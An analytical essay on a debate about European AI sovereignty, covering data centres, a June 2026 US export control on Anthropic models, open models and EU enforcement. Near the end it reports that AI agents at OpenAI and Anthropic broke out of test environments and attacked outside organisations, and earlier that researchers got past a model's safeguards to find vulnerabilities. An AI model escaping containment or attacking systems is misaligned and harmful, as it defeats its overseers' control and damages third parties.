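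Weiler agrees that agency is worth having as a means. But she replies that some ways of getting it make the later aims harder to reach, and that people should debate what Europe is willing to give up for leverage. Her argument is stronger, because "agency first" is a reason to seek leverage but not to prefer data centres to other ways of getting it.

Pmanen doubted that data centres would provide any. A data centre in Ireland or the Netherlands would use American chips and run American models, and an American company would manage it. Pmanen thought that approving many of these quickly would tie Europe to American suppliers for decades.

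Events in June 2026 partly tested this. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for a few trusted cybersecurity partners. On 12 June, the day after the scenario came out, the US government placed both models under export controls. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had to stop foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States. It could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An analysis in Lawfare called the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model, and Just Security described its breadth as unprecedented.

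The government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same, but it trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 returned at first only for approved American organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce.

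The order supports pmanen's argument because it applied to people by nationality, so a server in Lisbon would not have helped a Portuguese user. The order also counts somewhat against the idea that Europe could deter Washington by making a cut-off harmful to the United States. American customers also lost the models for 19 days, although the government may not have expected that. In Anthropic's account, a technical fix and talks with the government ended the dispute, and European pressure played no part.

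But the order concerned a security problem, and the scenario's main concern is a shortage. Maximilian Negele, who co-wrote the scenario, told Jahangir that the restriction had come sooner than the team expected and in a slightly different way. In a shortage, cutting off data centres in Europe might leave idle many chips that American companies had paid for, so Washington might hesitate. Frederike Kaltheuner, debating Negele on the same podcast, was not convinced and compared this hope to Europe's old belief that trade in energy would prevent a conflict with Russia.

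Neither side discusses whether the operator of a European data centre could lawfully and technically keep running an American company's model on its machines if Washington ordered the company to withdraw it. The location of the machines would matter a lot if the operator could do so, but much less if the supplier could disable the model from abroad. The contracts for new data centres would show which is the case.

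American policy could also make such contracts worthless. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington had asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The Center for American Progress argues that the government's "voluntary" framework for new models has in effect become a licensing system. The government had still not published the framework in October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was unknown whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

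A reader replied to pmanen that European and American interests need not conflict if American AI keeps the European economy strong. The scenario calls for Europe to stay competitive by using AI, and some of that AI will be American.

Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access*, are more pessimistic. Their main example is Lovable, a Stockholm company valued at $6.6 billion that lets people build apps by chatting with an AI. Lovable sends its users' prompts to models from Anthropic and Google. In April, images posted online appeared to show that Anthropic had made a similar app builder. A supplier can also raise its prices or change a model without notice, and much of what European customers pay goes to American model and cloud companies. Kaltheuner and Saari criticise a Commission report that counts more than 4,100 AI start-ups in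 the EU, together worth €161 billion, for recording where companies have their headquarters and not who captures the value.

This criticism applies more to software start-ups than to the rest of the economy. Anthropic is unlikely to compete with a Stuttgart machine-tool maker that uses AI to design parts. If AI saves the firm €10 million a year and costs it €3 million, the firm is €7 million better off, even if all €3 million goes to California. But a supplier with no serious rivals could raise the price to €9 million. The reader's argument therefore holds only if European customers can switch suppliers. Figures on what they save and pay would show how far it holds.

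Open models are the most obvious alternative. According to the research group Epoch AI, the gap between the frontier and the models behind it had shrunk to an average of three to four months by mid-2026, from as much as one to two years in 2023 and 2024. The best open models are Chinese. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so nobody can take back a copy that a European company has downloaded.

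Access to the next model is less certain. Negele told Jahangir in July that China had begun to restrict some open models. Sharma (2026) also warns in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the products built around them, which creates another kind of dependence.

Another article in Lawfare proposes "AI latency", the ability to build a good enough substitute quickly if access to the best models stops. For this, Europe would need open models, shared computing resources, skilled people and agreed thresholds for acting. This is the kind of alternative strategy Weiler asked for. It would still require compute under European control, though probably far less than 15 per cent of the world's total.

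Negele thinks compute will matter even if models become cheap and interchangeable, because it will still determine how intensively a country can use them. Kaltheuner replied that most of the profit would then go to the owners of the compute, who would be American. Both expect compute to be valuable, but they disagree about whether Europe gains enough by hosting machines it doesn't own.

### One race or several contests

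Pmanen blamed much of the scenario's gloom on its picture of AI as a race. A race ranks everyone on a single measure, and when that measure is AI models, Europe is far behind. Europe's other strengths then matter only if they improve its rank. Pmanen mentioned Europe's wealth, large single market, industry and people, and added that Europe gets on better with both Washington and Beijing than they do with each other.

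Pmanen's best example is ASML, the Dutch company whose chipmaking machines both rivals depend on. ASML ought to be Europe's strongest source of leverage, but at the end of the story it appears as a liability that Washington moves to seize. Pmanen thinks the race framing produced this reversal.

That is only partly fair, because in the story the Dutch also lack allies willing to stand up to Washington with them. Stopping ASML's deliveries would also work more slowly than the June order, which took two models offline almost at once. Existing chips would keep working, and the shortage would grow over months or years. So ASML may be of little use in a sudden crisis but still valuable in a long negotiation that Europe starts early.

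Orlowski, of the National University of Singapore, makes a similar case in *Running the Wrong Race*. He argues that AI is a category of technologies, including robotics, industrial systems and scientific tools, so Europe can be behind in one race and still choose where to compete in others. He wants Europe to build things that other countries need and cannot easily replace. Groups of member states could lead in different fields, much as members of the European Space Agency choose which optional programmes to fund.

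Pmanen later listed four conditions that the scenario's outlook requires:

1. AI becomes so advanced that economies without the very best model suffer devastating losses. Pmanen contrasted this with inequalities that countries manage today, such as Denmark's exclusive right to produce the drug Ozempic.
2. No competing company or country has a model close enough to the best one to soften those losses.
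3. AI does not become superintelligent, since that would create so much abundance that economic competition would no longer matter.
4. All this is likely enough to justify drastic changes to Europe's laws and economic priorities.

The second condition is the easiest to check, and a gap of three to four months counts against it for now. By the scenario's reasoning, though, the same gap would matter more when progress is faster.

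Pmanen's third condition is doubtful. A superintelligence could create abundance for the people who control it and leave everyone else more dependent than before, so the authors don't need to rule it out.

The fourth is a judgement about how much risk Europe should accept. If each of the other three had a 70 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three being true would be about 34 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). People insure their houses against much smaller risks, but they also consider the premium. Nobody in the thread estimated the probabilities or the cost.

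Weiler told EffectiveAdvocate that the scenario "falls into the same trap" as Anthropic did. She meant that both assume a race is inevitable and conclude that it is best to win, or in Europe's case to finish near the top, whatever harm the race itself does. She added in a footnote that this is a trap only from her own worldview. Negele told Jahangir that he does not see AI as an inevitable force, and that he works on AI governance because people need to shape it. His view of the technology is compatible with Weiler's, but he could still doubt that the United States and China will agree to stop competing.

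American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI. That November, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither the meeting nor the agreement limited the development of AI models.

Britain took a wider approach in November 2023, when it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where the United States, China, the EU and other governments signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI. The declaration set no binding limits, but Britain, a middle power, was able to start coordination without first acquiring a large share of the world's compute. Starting talks is easier than getting the United States and China to accept checks on their own companies, and EffectiveAdvocate's argument about leverage will matter more when a middle power asks them to do that.

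Companies can try to coordinate too, but may face legal trouble. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO set for blastoff in key test for AI boom* mentions a lawsuit claiming that leading AI companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate efforts to slow down.

All this shows that governments will talk about restraint. Showing that the race is avoidable in Weiler's sense would take an agreement that requires one of the leaders to make a sacrifice, such as delaying a model or giving foreign inspectors access.

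### European rules and American companies

Weiler admitted that she based her worry about environmental and labour standards on a general view of how companies lobby, not on research. Pmanen offered more specific evidence from an article by Antoine Vauchez about the EU's Omnibus bills, which loosen existing laws. Vauchez wrote that American technology companies had lobbied hard for changes to the EU's digital rules, and that American diplomats in Brussels had called for a suspension of the AI Act. Pmanen found it odd to recommend deregulation and fast permits as a defence against American pressure when American companies and officials were asking for the same things.

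A reader replied that pmanen was conflating the Omnibus, which has slightly deregulated AI, with permits, which determine how quickly someone can build a data centre. As far as the reader knew, the US government had shown no interest in permits. Pmanen called this a fair point.

The distinction is sound, but it is a better reply to pmanen than to Weiler. She is concerned about bargaining, and a company choosing between Spain and Virginia can ask for concessions on any rule it dislikes. Kaltheuner told Jahangir that governments in the United States already attract data centres with subsidies and weaker environmental protection.

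An issue brief from ICLE, a law and economics think tank, makes the opposite case, arguing that EU policy has real leverage through faster permits, better grids and deeper capital markets, and that Europe should not exclude cloud providers because of their nationality. Comparing the rules inside and outside the proposed building zones would show whether Weiler was right to worry about standards. She was right if the limits on water use, emissions or working hours differ, but not if only the deadlines do.

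Pmanen also asked who in the European Parliament would defend those limits. The centre-right and the liberals favour deregulation, but pmanen doubted they would resist American companies that wanted more. The Greens are opposed, and the Social Democrats and trade unions might support a building programme that promised workers a share of the gains. Weiler admitted she had not thought much about this side of the problem.

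Kaltheuner wants regulation to do more than protect standards. She told Jahangir that Europe should ask whether to let the same companies run clouds, build models and sell applications, and should make it easier for customers to switch suppliers. Negele was open to the idea and thought it compatible with some of the scenario's recommendations. Kaltheuner and Saari's series leaves open whether Europe should build more data centres, and how many. Rules of the kind Kaltheuner describes would affect whether new data centres made Europe less dependent or only gave American suppliers more customers.

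It is less clear whether Brussels can enforce such rules against American companies, but this may soon be tested. The Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce the AI Act against general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments over the summer. OpenAI's breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic's attacked three organisations.

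The Commission asked both companies for information in October. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal investigations that month or in January, although a spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covers such incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were testing their models at the time. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

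Both companies replied to the Commission, so European law has some influence over them, but answering questions is a small burden. The US government had two models taken offline within a day of its order, whereas the Commission had still not opened a formal case months after the breaches. An investigation that has to hold up in court is bound to be slower than an export control. Even so, the contrast fits Orlowski's warning that rules without capacity amount to "dependence management rather than sovereignty".

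A stronger test would be a decision that forced one of the companies to change how it tests its models everywhere, or to keep a model off the European market. If the company complied, Weiler would have good evidence that regulation gives Europe real power. If it left the market, or if the Commission backed down for fear of Washington, the scenario's argument would be the better one.
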